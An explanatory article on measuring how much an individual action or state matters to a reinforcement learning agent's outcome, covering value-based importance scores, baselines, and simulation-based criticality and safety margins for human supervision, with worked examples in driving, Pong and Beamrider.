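# Action importance in reinforcement learning

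## What it means for an action to matter

Action importance measures how much one choice by a trained agent changes what happens afterwards. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program (the agent) learns by trial and error to collect reward from its surroundings (the environment). The agent may play a video game, steer a robot or search the web for an answer. It makes many choices along the way, and anyone who wants to check or explain its behaviour has to decide which ones to examine.

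Most of an agent's actions matter little. *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of Pong, an early video game with paddles and a ball. While the ball is far away, it hardly matters which way the paddle moves, because the agent has plenty of time to correct a mistake. Once the ball is close, a wrong move can lose the point.

*CARL* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured this unevenness in a language-model agent that answers questions by searching the web. Across 70 tasks, the agent passed through 294 situations. In each one, the researchers sampled alternative actions, let the agent finish the task without randomness, and recorded how much the final reward varied. The reward barely varied in more than half of the situations, but in about 10% its standard deviation was above 0.4. The highest possible standard deviation is 0.5 if a reward can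 only be 0 or 1.

In *Ranking Policy Decisions*, Pouget, Chockler and colleagues (2020) took agents trained on grid mazes, a pole-balancing task and Atari games, and replaced some of their choices with a simple default such as "repeat the previous action". The agents scored as well as before, or slightly worse, even when they used the default in most situations, often 90% of them. This worked only when the researchers picked the right situations to override. Performance dropped when they instead kept the agent's own choices in the situations it visited most often.

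### The basic terms

A driver on a motorway is approaching the exit for home. The *state* is the situation at one moment: the car's position, speed and lane, and the traffic around it. An *action* is one thing the driver can do next, which here means taking the exit, staying in lane or pulling over onto the hard shoulder.

The *available actions*, written A(s), are the actions the agent can take in state s. For example, a driver a hundred metres past the slip road can no longer take the exit. *Inapplicable Actions Learning for Knowledge Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) observes that standard algorithms have mostly ignored this restriction and use the same list of actions in every state. According to *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021), when the agent picks an unavailable action, the environment may impose a large penalty, substitute a valid action or do nothing.

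Availability also affects which plan is best. In a small example from *Planning and Learning with Stochastic Action Sets* (2018), an agent can stay where it is for a steady reward or move to a second state, where the attractive action is available only some of the time. An agent that plans as if that action were always available keeps moving there, even when the action is available less than half the time and staying would earn more.

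A *policy* is the rule the agent uses to pick an action in each state. The rule may assign a fixed probability to each action. Suppose our driver takes the exit 80% of the time, stays in lane 20% of the time and never pulls over.

After each step the agent receives a reward, which is just a number. The *return* is the total reward from a given moment on, usually with a discount on later rewards:

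G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward that arrives ten steps later than another counts for about 35% as much. For the driver, the reward is −1 for every minute on the road and γ is 1, so the return is minus the number of minutes left to travel.

The *action value*, Q(s,a), is the expected return when the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. The *state value*, V(s), is the expected return when the agent follows its policy from state s onward. Suppose home is 10 minutes away by this exit, 25 minutes by the next one, and 40 minutes if the driver first pulls over. If the return is minus the travel time in minutes, the action values are −10, −25 and −40. If the driver takes this exit with probability 0.8 and the next one with probability 0.2, the state value is 0.8 × (−10) + 0.2 × (−25) = −13.

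The *advantage* of an action, Q(s,a) − V(s), is how much better it is than the policy's average in that state. Taking the exit has an advantage of +3 minutes and staying in lane has one of −12. Weighted by how often the driver does each, the advantages cancel out (0.8 × 3 = 0.2 × 12). Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015) note in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that this holds for every policy.

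A state can have a low value even when the choice of action there makes little difference. A driver stuck in a jam between two exits has a low state value and nothing to decide. Likewise, if roadworks add 30 minutes to every route, the state value V falls by 30 but the gaps between the action values stay the same. *Relative Value Learning* (Höftmann, Robine and Harmeling, 2026) presents a training method based on this fact. Its agents learn only the differences in value between states, and they were competitive with a standard method on 49 Atari games.

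Some agents learn an estimate of Q during training, which a person can read directly. Otherwise, researchers usually estimate Q with *rollouts*, which are simulated continuations of an episode (one run of the task) from a given state. They put the simulated car back at the exit, force one action, let the policy drive the rest of the way, and record the return. They repeat this and average the returns. Shen and colleagues got their figures this way, but found that it took too much computation for routine use.

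Finally, the *horizon* is the number of steps ahead that a score covers. Over a horizon of one minute, taking the exit and staying in lane both take up one minute of the driver's time, so the choice appears not to matter. Over a horizon of half an hour, the two actions differ by 15 minutes.

### Three questions about one decision

"Was that an important action?" can mean several things, and papers in this field do not always say which.

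In one sense, an action matters if it is the best one available, meaning the one with the highest action value. This doesn't depend on how much higher its value is than the others. For example, a driver's best action is to take the exit whether that saves 15 minutes or 15 seconds.

Another question is whether the choice of action matters in a given state. That depends on how much the values of the available actions differ, and a score for it is called a *state importance*. Spielberg and Azaria (2018), in *The Concept of Criticality in Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a student driver approaching an obstacle. Her teacher tells her to watch out but not whether to brake or steer, so she knows that the choice matters but not which action is best. Spielberg and Azaria call how much the choice matters *criticality* and score it from 0 to 1. A state with only one available action gets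 0, and *Criticality-Based Varying Step-Number Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also gives 0 to a state in which every action leads to the same expected return.

A *critical state* is one whose state importance is above a chosen threshold, so which states count as critical depends partly on that choice. *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (2018) and *Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return* (2020) both define the term this way but compute importance differently.

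The remaining meaning is whether a particular action mattered. A score for one action in one state is an *action importance*, and it can be low where the state importance is high. Suppose two lanes both lead into the exit, with a concrete barrier beside them. The state importance is high because steering into the barrier would cause a crash, but the action importance of choosing the left lane is low because the right lane would have worked just as well.

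An action can also be optimal and unimportant at once. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe a toy environment in which the agent's first action alone settles whether the final reward will be 1 or 0. After a good first action, anything the agent does is optimal, since everything leads to the same reward. None of those later actions contributed to the success. (Credit assignment, the subject of their survey, is the problem of working out which past actions earned a reward.)

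The same survey raises two complications. First, how much an action matters depends on what the agent does next. Picking up a key, for example, is worth nothing if the policy never opens the door. Second, a good action can precede a bad result by chance, as when the driver takes the exit and meets an overturned lorry on the slip road. Most scores in use are based on expected returns, so meeting the lorry does not change the decision's score. Judging what an action caused in one actual run requires different methods.

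### Feature importance is something else

Much of the research on explaining reinforcement learning agents is about the inputs to a choice rather than its consequences. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) defines *feature importance* as identifying the features of a state that affect which action the agent picks. If a driver left the motorway, for example, feature importance could show whether the road sign or the satnav led to that choice, but not whether leaving there saved any time.

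In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2026) reviewed more than 250 papers and counted 54 that explain single actions by feature importance. Only four identify the most important steps, states or actions within a given run, and another eight summarise a policy by its critical states.

One common technique is the saliency map, a picture of what the agent observes that highlights the regions that most affected its choice. One way to make such a map is to blur a small patch of the image, measure how much the policy's output changes, and repeat for the other patches. Milani and colleagues consider saliency maps insufficient for explaining reinforcement learning agents because the conclusions people draw from them are highly subjective.

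Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the credit for a joint result among the players. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) illustrates them with a parliament in which two parties have 49 seats each and a third has 2. Any two parties make a majority, so each party gets a Shapley value of one third. In reinforcement learning, the features of the state take the place of the parties. The method measures how much the probability of an action changes when a feature becomes known, averaged over all combinations of other features that might already be known. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) points out that the number of combinations doubles with every added feature, which rules out exact calculation for most real problems. Shapley values can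 also divide up the expected return, but the credit still goes to features of the state, not to actions.

*Causal Explanation for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a one-step example in which the part of the state that determines the best action has little effect on the reward. The state consists of two numbers, S₁ and S₂, and the agent picks a third number, a, all between −1 and 1. The reward is 100 × S₂ + a × S₁. The best policy is to pick −1 if S₁ is negative and 1 otherwise, so the choice depends only on S₁. S₂, which the agent can't affect, determines nearly all of the reward. The choice of action can change the reward by at most 2 points, while S₂ can change it by up to 200.

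### Every score needs a baseline

An action mattered if things would have gone differently with something else in its place. This alternative is called the *baseline*, and the action's score depends on it. Taking the exit saves 15 minutes compared with staying in lane and 30 compared with pulling over. On an empty, straight stretch of road, holding the wheel steady makes no difference compared with drifting into the next lane, but a large difference compared with swerving into the barrier.

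Researchers have compared actions against several baselines. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) presents two common ones: Amir and Amir compare the best action with the worst, and Huang and colleagues compare it with the average. Pignatelli and colleagues describe the "action gap", usually the distance from the best action to the second best. *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* uses random actions for a set number of consecutive steps, and Pouget and colleagues use a default. *A Framework of Explanation Generation toward Reliable Autonomous Robots* (2021) compares having an action available with not having it, and defines importance as the effect of "being able to select" the action on reaching the goal.

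| Baseline | What takes the place of the action | For the driver who took the exit |
|---|---|---|
| Worst | The available action with the lowest action value | Pulling over onto the hard shoulder |
| Average | The mean over the available actions, with equal weights or with the policy's own probabilities | An equal mix of all three actions, or the driver's usual mix of exit and lane |
| Next-best | The best of the other available actions | Staying in lane until the next exit |
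| Random | An action drawn by lot, for one step or for several | Whatever the draw produces, perhaps for the next few minutes |
| Default | A fixed, simple rule | Staying in lane, as the car was already doing |
| Absent | Nothing; the agent chooses again without this option | The exit is closed, and the driver does whatever they would do then |

Some of these are the same in easy cases. Here, the next-best action and the default action are both to stay in lane, and a single random action has the same expected value as the equally weighted average. The first two can differ when the default is a poor action, and the last two when the random actions continue for several steps.

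The two kinds of average can give very different results. If a more reliable driver always takes this exit, the state value becomes −10, the same as the action value. Because the advantage compares an action with the driver's own habits, the advantage of taking the exit is then zero, even though missing it would still add 15 minutes to the trip.

Changing one action may also reveal less than expected. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023) tried choosing states by the differences between their action values, to show people what would have happened after another action. In those states, the agents tended to return to their original path after the changed action, so the two runs looked almost identical.

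### Two states to compare

In the small example used for the main formulas, an agent receives a reward of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, with no discount, so each action's value is its probability of success. The agent has four actions in each of two states, X and Y, and takes the first action in both.

| State | Action 1 (taken) | Action 2 | Action 3 | Action 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
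| Y | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

An agent picks the best action in two states, X and Y, with a 90% chance of success in each. In X, two of the three alternatives would have done nearly as well, and the third would have been disastrous. In Y, any alternative would have lowered the chance of success by 60 percentage points, though none is as bad as the worst action in X. Someone with time to review only one of these decisions has to decide which state matters more.

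## Scores read off the agent's own action values

Comparing X and Y takes the least computation when a researcher uses the agent's own estimates of Q, which many agents produce with a neural network. Scores based on these estimates need no new simulation, so a researcher can score every state in a long recording with very little extra computation. Researchers can combine the estimates in several ways, which give different rankings of which states matter more.

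All the scores below are state importances, so X would get the same score if the agent had blundered into action 4.

### Five formulas

The oldest of these scores is the best action value minus the worst:

I(s) = max Q(s,a) − min Q(s,a)

The difference between the highest and lowest action values is 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80 in X and 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60 in Y. Clouse (1996), in *On integrating apprentice learning and reinforcement learning*, used this difference to approximate a learner's confidence in a state, so that the learner could ask a teacher for help when its confidence was low. Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, instead computed it from the values of a fully trained teacher, and argued that it then measures how much the state matters.

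Their teacher agent watched a student agent learn the same game and could advise it only a fixed number of times. Under a rule called importance advising, the teacher gave advice only in states where its highest action value exceeded its lowest by at least a threshold amount. In Pac-Man, one of the games tested, the teacher could give advice 1,000 times, about half the number of steps in one well-played game. When teacher and student used the same learning algorithm and the same description of the game, students learned faster with importance advising than when the teacher gave all its advice at the start.

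The improvement was small, and it disappeared in one pairing where teacher and student used different algorithms. The comparison also favours importance advising somewhat, because Torrey and Taylor tried ten thresholds for each pair of agents and reported the best one. Students did better still when they announced each move in advance and the teacher corrected only their mistakes in important states. *HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) later used the gap between the best and worst action values to choose which moments of an agent's play to show people.

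A second formula is the variance of the action values. Karino, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi derived it in *Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return* by asking how much of the uncertainty about the return goes away once the action is known:

SI(s) = Var[G | s] − E[Var[G | s,a]] = Var[Q(s,a)]

Here G is the return, and every action gets equal weight. Suppose an agent in X picks one of its four actions at random. It succeeds with probability 0.6625, so the variance of the outcome (1 or 0) is 0.6625 × 0.3375 = 0.224. Once the action is known, an average variance of 0.117 remains because of chance and later choices. The choice of action accounts for the other 0.107. For Y the same calculation gives 0.248 − 0.180 = 0.068.

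Huang and colleagues subtract the average action value from the best in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*:

C(s) = max Q(s,a) − (1/n) Σ Q(s,a)

where n is the number of actions. This is the expected cost of one random action in place of the best one. The average is 0.66 in X and 0.45 in Y, so the scores are 0.24 and 0.45. If an agent has learned state values but no action values, a researcher can still estimate Q by simulating one step for each action and reading the value of the state it leads to.

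The *action gap* is the best action value minus the second best. It is 0.05 in X and 0.60 in Y. Farahmand's *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning* introduced it to explain why agents often perform almost perfectly while their value estimates are still far off. In the two-action case it considers, the better action still has the higher estimate if the error in each estimate is less than half the gap, so more accurate estimates wouldn't change the agent's choice. That means errors below 0.025 in X and below 0.30 in Y have no effect on the choice. A small gap also limits the loss from a wrong choice. An agent that mistakes action 2 for the best action in X loses only 0.05.

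Farahmand illustrated this with a random walk along a chain of 500 states. After k rounds of computation, the largest error in the action values had shrunk in proportion to 0.95^k, but the loss in performance had shrunk roughly in proportion to 0.95^(1.85k). At those rates, 50 rounds cut the error by a factor of 13 and the loss by a factor of about 115.

The last formula uses the policy instead of the action values. *Entropy* measures how evenly a policy spreads its choices:

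H(s) = −Σ π(a|s) ln π(a|s)

where π(a|s) is the probability of taking action a in state s. With four actions, H is 0 if the agent always takes the same one and 1.39 if it takes all four equally often. Low entropy means that the agent strongly prefers a few actions, which suggests that the choice matters. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, for instance, treats low entropy as a sign of a good state from which to start an alternative run for comparison.

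To compute the entropy in X and Y, we need to know how often the agent takes each action. Suppose its training rewarded it for acting randomly where doing so barely lowers its return, as explained below. It might then choose the four actions in X with probabilities of about 0.51, 0.31, 0.19 and 0.0002, and take action 1 in Y more than 99% of the time. The entropy is 1.02 in X and 0.05 in Y.

| Score | State X | State Y | More important state |
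|---|---|---|---|
| Best minus worst | 0.80 | 0.60 | X |
| Variance | 0.107 | 0.068 | X |
| Best minus average | 0.24 | 0.45 | Y |
| Best minus next-best (action gap) | 0.05 | 0.60 | Y |
| Entropy (lower means more important) | 1.02 | 0.05 | Y |

### One terrible action

The disagreement comes from action 4 in X, which succeeds only 10% of the time. Without it, best minus worst in X would fall from 0.80 to 0.10, and the variance from 0.107 to 0.002. The action gap leaves out action 4, and best minus average includes it only as one of the four values in the average.

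No competent agent would take action 4, so its value has little bearing on such an agent's decision in X. Amir and Amir acknowledge this problem with their own score, and suggest that it may make no sense when there are many possible actions, because agents will never consider the worst one. For someone reviewing a well-trained agent, Y is the better state to look at, because even the second-best action there is a serious mistake.

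The worst action matters more when the agent is still learning. Torrey and Taylor's students were beginners and might well have tried it. Karino and colleagues also wanted to help agents learn. Their main example was a maze of 121 cells with a column of cliffs down the middle, broken by a single gap. Falling off a cliff ended the episode with a reward of −1, and reaching the goal earned +1. The variance was highest in the gap, where a step up or down leads off a cliff.

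In their method, the agent takes the action with the highest estimated value 95% of the time in high-variance states, and explores more freely elsewhere. This cut the median number of steps needed to learn the shortest path from 22,815 to 6,450. The action gap would have given a low score to the most dangerous cell in the maze, the one between the cliffs. An agent there can go right towards the goal or step back to the left, which adds only two moves, so its two best actions have nearly the same value.

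The action gap has the same weakness whenever there are two good actions. In the example with two lanes into the exit and a barrier beside them, the gap is zero, but the best action value minus the average would still be large.

*Criticality-Based Varying Step-Number Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning* suggests a compromise: weighting the variance by how often the agent takes each action. With the probabilities used for the entropy above, the weighted variance is 0.0016 in X and 0.0026 in Y, so Y now comes first. But if an agent always takes the same action in a state, the weighted variance there is zero, however bad the alternatives are.

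### Many available actions

Scores also behave differently as the number of actions grows. A car on an empty road might have 100 possible steering angles, one of which steers into a wall and succeeds with probability 0.10, while the other 99 succeed with probability 0.90. On a narrow mountain pass, one angle might succeed with probability 0.90 and the other 99 with probability 0.10.

| Score | One bad angle in 100 | One good angle in 100 |
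|---|---|---|
| Best minus worst | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Variance | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| Best minus average | 0.008 | 0.79 |
| Best minus next-best | 0 | 0.80 |

Neither best minus worst nor variance distinguishes the empty road from the mountain pass. Variance is tiny in both because 99 of the 100 values are identical. If a researcher compared these states with X by variance, even the mountain pass would look unimportant.

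Continuous actions, such as real steering, create another problem for the action gap. In their driving experiment, Huang and colleagues divided the range of steering changes into 200 possible actions. With a division that fine, the second-best action is usually almost identical to the best one, so the gap will be close to zero even when the car has to swerve. Subtracting the average action value from the best one avoids this problem. For a simulated walking robot with continuous movements, Karino and colleagues estimated the variance of the action values from 1,000 random actions per state. This requires more calls to the network but still no simulation of the robot.

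Errors in the values also distort some scores more when there are more actions. Suppose that all actions in a state are equally good, so the state's true importance is zero, but the agent's estimates of their values have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. Best minus worst will average about 0.10 with four actions and about 0.25 with 100, because the largest and smallest of many errors lie further apart. The error in best minus average is half as large. The variance stays near 0.002 in both cases.

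### Badly estimated values

All the value-based scores assume that the agent's estimates are roughly right. Amir and Amir warn that a poorly trained agent may fail to recognise states that people would consider important. For example, an agent that has never learned that ghosts are dangerous may assign similar values to running towards a ghost and running away from it. Its best-minus-worst score would then be low even when it is about to lose the game.

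This is hard to detect because a small difference between the best and worst action values can be read in two ways. Clouse took it as a sign that the learner was unsure, while Torrey and Taylor took it as a sign that the choice didn't matter. The difference alone isn't enough to tell which reading is correct. Torrey and Taylor could use theirs because their teacher had finished learning. But in *An Advising Framework for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Silva, Glatt and Costa let several agents advise each other while all of them were still learning. An adviser's estimates may then be unreliable, and so may any importance score computed from them.

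To see how the scores change during training, Karino and colleagues saved the walking robot's value estimates at regular intervals and compared the ten highest-variance states at each point with the final ten. In some runs, but not all, performance rose sharply soon after a state close to one of the final ten first appeared in the list. If the final scores are right, a list of critical states made before that point would have missed important ones. The comparison can't confirm the final scores, because the researchers assumed the final list was correct.

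As one remedy, Amir and Amir propose combining the importance scores of several agents. This would help if the agents make different mistakes, but not if they all misjudge the same situation.

Even accurate estimates depend on the training method. *Increasing the Action Gap* (Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this with an agent that can eat cake or abstain. Eating earns an immediate reward of 1 but half the time leads to a bad state the agent can't leave, and the example is set up so that abstaining is slightly better. Standard action values compare abstaining with eating cake once and then abstaining for good, so the action gap is a small number, ε.

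Bellemare and colleagues changed the learning rule so that an agent that returns to the same state is assumed to repeat its action. The value of eating cake then becomes the value of continuing to eat until the agent ends up in the bad state. The gap grows to ε/(1 − γ/2), which is about 1.8ε if the discount factor γ is 0.9. This helps in training because a larger gap makes the choice of action more robust to errors. However, comparing importance scores between agents requires caution, because the best action is still to abstain, and two agents trained under the two rules would behave identically but have different scores.

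### Reward scales and thresholds

Value-based scores depend on the scale of the reward. For the driver on the motorway, the difference between the best and worst action values is 30 when the reward counts minutes and 1,800 when it counts seconds, and the variance is 3,600 times larger in seconds. The decision is the same in both cases, so a score of 30 can't be interpreted without knowing the scale.

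A threshold that works for one agent can therefore fail for another, even in the same game. In Torrey and Taylor's Pac-Man experiments, the best threshold for giving advice was 50 when both agents used one description of the game and 200 when both used another. Across all the Pac-Man pairings they reported, the best threshold ranged from 20 to 250.

A common way around this is to rank the states and call a fixed share of them critical. Huang et al. and Karino et al. both used the top 10%. Karino et al. also tried shares between 5% and 50%, and found that this made little difference to how well their agents learned. Ranking removes the units, but it labels 10% of states critical even in a task where no choice matters much, so a dangerous task and a harmless one end up with the same share of critical states.

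Gross and Spieker (2025), in *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, used a fixed threshold to study what happens inside an agent's network. Their agent drives a simulated taxi, picks up passengers and has to avoid running out of fuel. They used a model checker, a program that works out exactly which states the agent can reach and with what probability, to find 206 states connected with completing two jobs. They labelled a state critical if its best and worst action values differed by at least 100, which applied to 22 states.

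For each group, they then built a graph of the network in which two neurons have a strong link if their activity tends to rise and fall together. The most influential neuron was in the fourth layer for critical states and in the third for the rest. In critical states, the three most influential inputs concerned the passenger's destination and whether the passenger was on board. In the other states, the destination and the taxi's east–west position ranked highest.

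The two graphs were otherwise similar. When Gross and Spieker grouped neurons that tend to be active together, the clusters for critical and non-critical states overlapped by about 93%, so the agent seems to use largely the same parts of its network for both. With only 22 critical states, the differences between the graphs could depend heavily on the threshold. Because the label is based on the best action value minus the worst, a state like X, with three good actions and one terrible one, would count as more critical than a state like Y.

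### Policies that look certain everywhere

Entropy has no units of reward and needs no action values, so it avoids several of these problems. It also works directly for continuous actions. But it is only informative if the agent acts randomly where its choice doesn't matter, and ordinary training doesn't encourage this. An agent that maximises reward may always take action 1 in X, because 0.90 is more than 0.85. It would do the same in Y, and the entropy would be 0 in both states. *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* points out that, by this measure, such an agent treats every state as critical.

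Huang and colleagues therefore used *maximum-entropy reinforcement learning*, which adds a bonus for randomness to the reward at every step. The agent learns to maximise the expected value of

Σ γᵗ [rₜ + α H(sₜ)]

where rₜ is the reward at step t and α sets the size of the bonus. In Y, the agent would give up a lot of reward by acting randomly, so it sticks to action 1. In X, it can alternate between the first three actions at little cost and collect the bonus. If the action values are fixed, the best policy under this objective picks each action with a probability proportional to e^(Q/α). The probabilities used for X and Y above follow from this rule with α = 0.1.

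The size of the bonus affects the result. With α = 2, the bonus outweighs the differences in value, and the agent acts almost at random in both states. The entropy is then 1.375 in X and 1.377 in Y, which makes X slightly more important. For large α, entropy ranks states with the same number of actions in the same order as variance does, so one terrible action again has a large effect on the ranking.

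Even with the bonus, Huang and colleagues found action values more reliable than entropy for identifying critical states. Their explanation is that a policy can learn to collect the bonus without really acting at random. One example they give is *action clipping*, in which the environment replaces any command beyond a permitted limit with the limit itself. Suppose a car accepts steering commands between −1 and 1 and treats anything lower than −1 as −1. In an emergency that calls for a full left turn, the policy can spread its commands between −1 and −5. The entropy is high, which suggests that the choice doesn't matter, but the car turns fully left every time. Action values avoid this error because they reflect what happens after a command.

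The entropy score is also better suited to agents trained with the bonus. Adding the bonus to a finished agent means retraining it, which produces a different policy from the one that needed checking. If the agent has learned action values, the best-minus-average score is usually the safer choice because it works with or without the bonus.

### Mistakes that last a fraction of a second

An action value is the return an agent can expect if it takes an action once and then goes back to its policy. If each step is very short, a competent agent can correct almost any single mistake. Bellemare and colleagues trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal one kilometre away, with a new decision every hundredth of a second. A successful ride took 50,000 steps or more, and each step contributed little to the outcome.

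In a task like this, all the value-based scores can be small in nearly every state, even though steering badly for a full second would tip the bicycle over. The differences between the actions' values may then be smaller than the errors in the agent's estimates, which would make the ranking of states mostly noise. Making each decision last longer would increase the differences, but the agent's learned values apply only to single steps of the original length.

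## Replacing the agent's actions and running the episode again

Action values measure the effect of a single mistake, not a longer lapse such as a full second of bad steering on the bicycle. To measure the effect of a longer lapse, researchers reset a simulator to the moment in question, replace the agent's actions for a while, and compare the outcomes. This avoids relying on the agent's estimates, which may be wrong, but it takes far more computation. As with any baseline, the result also depends on what replaces the agent's actions.

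### Several random actions in a row

Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, proposed random replacements, and later set out the method in full in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*. Their measure, *true criticality*, is the expected return if the agent follows its policy throughout, minus the expected return if its next n actions are random:

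c(t,n) = E[G | policy throughout] − E[G | n random actions from step t, then the policy]

G is the discounted return from step t onward. Each random action is equally likely to be any of the agent's available actions, including the one it would have taken anyway. True criticality is in units of reward, so a value of 2 means that n random actions would lower the agent's discounted return by 2 on average.

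When n = 1 and the agent takes its best action, true criticality equals the best action value minus the average action value, which is 0.24 in X and 0.45 in Y. This no longer holds when the agent makes a mistake. If the agent in X were about to take action 4, true criticality would be 0.10 − 0.66 = −0.56, because a random action would usually be better.

A larger n can reveal important moments that replacing a single action would not. Suppose a Pong agent has three actions, only one of which moves the paddle towards the ball, and it loses the point only if it fails to choose that action four times in a row. One, two or three random actions don't lose the point, because the policy still has time to correct them. Four random actions lose it with probability (2/3)⁴, or about 20%.

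Grushin and colleagues considered replacing the agent's choice with the worst action instead, but they would have had to rely on the agent's own estimates to identify that action, and the one it rates lowest may be harmless. They also rejected using the variance of the return under random actions. In their example, an agent chooses among 21 actions. If its chosen action gives a reward of 100 and all the others give −100, taking a random action instead reduces the reward by 190 on average. If the rewards are evenly spaced from −100 to 100, the average reduction is only 100, but the variance is twice as high.

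### Estimating true criticality by simulation

An agent with four actions can produce about 18 billion billion different sequences of 32 random actions, so an exact calculation is out of the question. Grushin and colleagues estimate the average from a sample:

1. Run the episode under the policy up to step t and save the state.
2. Continue under the policy for h more steps and add up the discounted rewards.
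3. Go back to the saved state, take n random actions, let the policy choose for the rest of the h steps, and add up the discounted rewards. Repeat this N times with new random actions.
4. Subtract the average total in step 3 from the total in step 2.

This procedure assumes that the environment is deterministic, meaning that the same actions always lead to the same result. Otherwise, one run in step 2 may be lucky or unlucky, and the researcher has to average over many runs there too. The procedure also assumes that the simulator can save a state and return to it. If it can't, the researcher can replay the agent's actions from the start of the episode, but only in a deterministic environment. The method doesn't work when neither assumption holds, as with a delivery robot on a real street, so scoring the robot's decisions this way requires a simulation of the street.

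Stopping after h steps leaves out later rewards, which causes a *horizon error*. If the loss of reward is spread evenly over time, the share of the discounted loss that falls after step h is γ^h. To keep this share below a tolerated error ε, h must be at least

h = ln ε / ln γ

With a discount factor of 0.99 and a tolerated error of 0.01, this gives 458.2, so each run has to last 459 steps. With a discount factor of 0.999, each run would have to last 4,603 steps.

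The rule is less reliable when rewards are rare. If the only reward comes 600 steps later, a run of 459 steps ends before reaching it, and the estimate is zero however much the choice matters. The agent would value that reward at only 0.2% of its full size, so the error is small in absolute terms, but the estimates could still miss the only decisions that affect the outcome.

Each estimate also has *sampling error*, because N random trials may not be typical. Grushin and colleagues ran at least ten trials for each estimate and continued until they were 95% confident that the average was within 0.2 reward points of the true value. This takes about 100 trials if the loss has a standard deviation of 1 across trials, and about 400 if the standard deviation is 2.

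That tolerance would be too loose for X and Y, whose scores differ by only 0.21. Estimating the average success rate of a random action to within 0.02 would take more than 2,000 trials in each state. Grushin and colleagues needed about a week on one desktop computer to score 4,000 moments, each with six values of n.

### From a fast score to a safety margin

A person supervising a drone needs to know at once whether the next few seconds are dangerous. Grushin and colleagues therefore use true criticality to calibrate a faster score, which they call *proxy criticality*. Any score can serve as the proxy if it can be computed immediately from the agent's observations and tends to rise with true criticality.

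They used versions of best minus worst. One of their training methods, APE-X, produces agents with action values, so the formula applied directly. The other, A3C, produces agents that assign a probability to each action. For these, they subtracted the logarithm of the lowest probability from the logarithm of the highest.

For each agent, the researchers ran 1,000 episodes and picked one step from each. They recorded the proxy score at that step and estimated the true criticality for 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 random actions. Since most steps have low proxy scores, they picked half at random and the other half to cover the range of scores more evenly. They then smoothed the results and found the true criticality that 95% of steps with a given proxy score fall below.

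The *safety margin* is the largest number of random actions for which the 95% level stays within a loss that the user is willing to accept. Suppose a user accepts a loss of 0.5 points, and that at the current proxy score the 95% level is 0.1 for one random action, 0.3 for two and 0.8 for four. The safety margin is then 2, although three random actions, which were not tested, might also be acceptable. Looking up a margin in the finished table requires no simulation.

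A supervisor can act on a safety margin more easily than on a proxy score, because a margin of 2 means the agent can probably safely take two careless actions.

### Results in Pong and Beamrider

Grushin and colleagues tested the method on Pong and on Beamrider, a game in which the player's ship shoots at enemy ships. Their Pong agents were close to perfect, while their Beamrider agents played at an intermediate level.

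In Beamrider, one random action had little effect on the A3C agent unless the proxy score was above 5, but sixteen had a noticeable effect even at a proxy score of 1. The relationship was less regular in Pong, where moments with proxy scores between 4 and 8 mattered more for the A3C agent than expected from their scores. For the APE-X agent, 32 random actions sometimes did less damage than 16. The agent could play badly for some time after the random actions ended and lose a second point. In some cases this was more likely after 16 random actions than after 32.

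The researchers checked the 95% levels by calculating them from 80% of the moments and testing them on the rest. Across both games, both agents and all six values of n, 93% to 100% of the test moments stayed below the level. The margins are therefore about as reliable as intended, even though the proxy score poorly predicts the true criticality of any one moment.

They also recorded the safety margins just before the agent lost its ship in 100 episodes of Beamrider. With an accepted loss of 1 point, the average margins were:

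| Agent | All steps | Four steps before the loss | Two steps before | One step before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APE-X | 4.7 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| A3C | 9.2 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 2.5 |

The margins fall only shortly before a loss. Four steps before losing its ship, the APE-X agent still had almost the same margin as usual, so a human supervisor would have very little time to react.

For the A3C agent, 47% of losses came directly after a moment in the top 5% of proxy scores, which corresponds to the lowest 5% of safety margins. If proxy scores were unrelated to losses, the figure would be about 5%. Grushin and colleagues conclude that supervising 5% of decisions could prevent almost half of this agent's losses. That would require a supervisor who reacts in time and knows a better action. For the APE-X agent, the figure was only 22%, so most of its losses would have happened without supervision.

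True criticality would be a poor warning of these losses. When an agent is about to destroy its own ship, random actions can hardly make things worse, so the true criticality is low, as with the agent about to take action 4 in X. Grushin and colleagues suggest that the proxy works better here because the agent learned it from many similar situations, and in most of them it acted well and a different action would have led to a worse result. They leave open whether a better definition of criticality could remove this mismatch.

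### Important moments that a test can miss

Researchers often check an importance score with a *fidelity test*. They change the agent's actions at the highest-scoring steps and see whether the return falls more than when they change actions at other steps. Grushin and colleagues object that these tests are liable to miss *false negatives*, which are moments that matter but have low scores.

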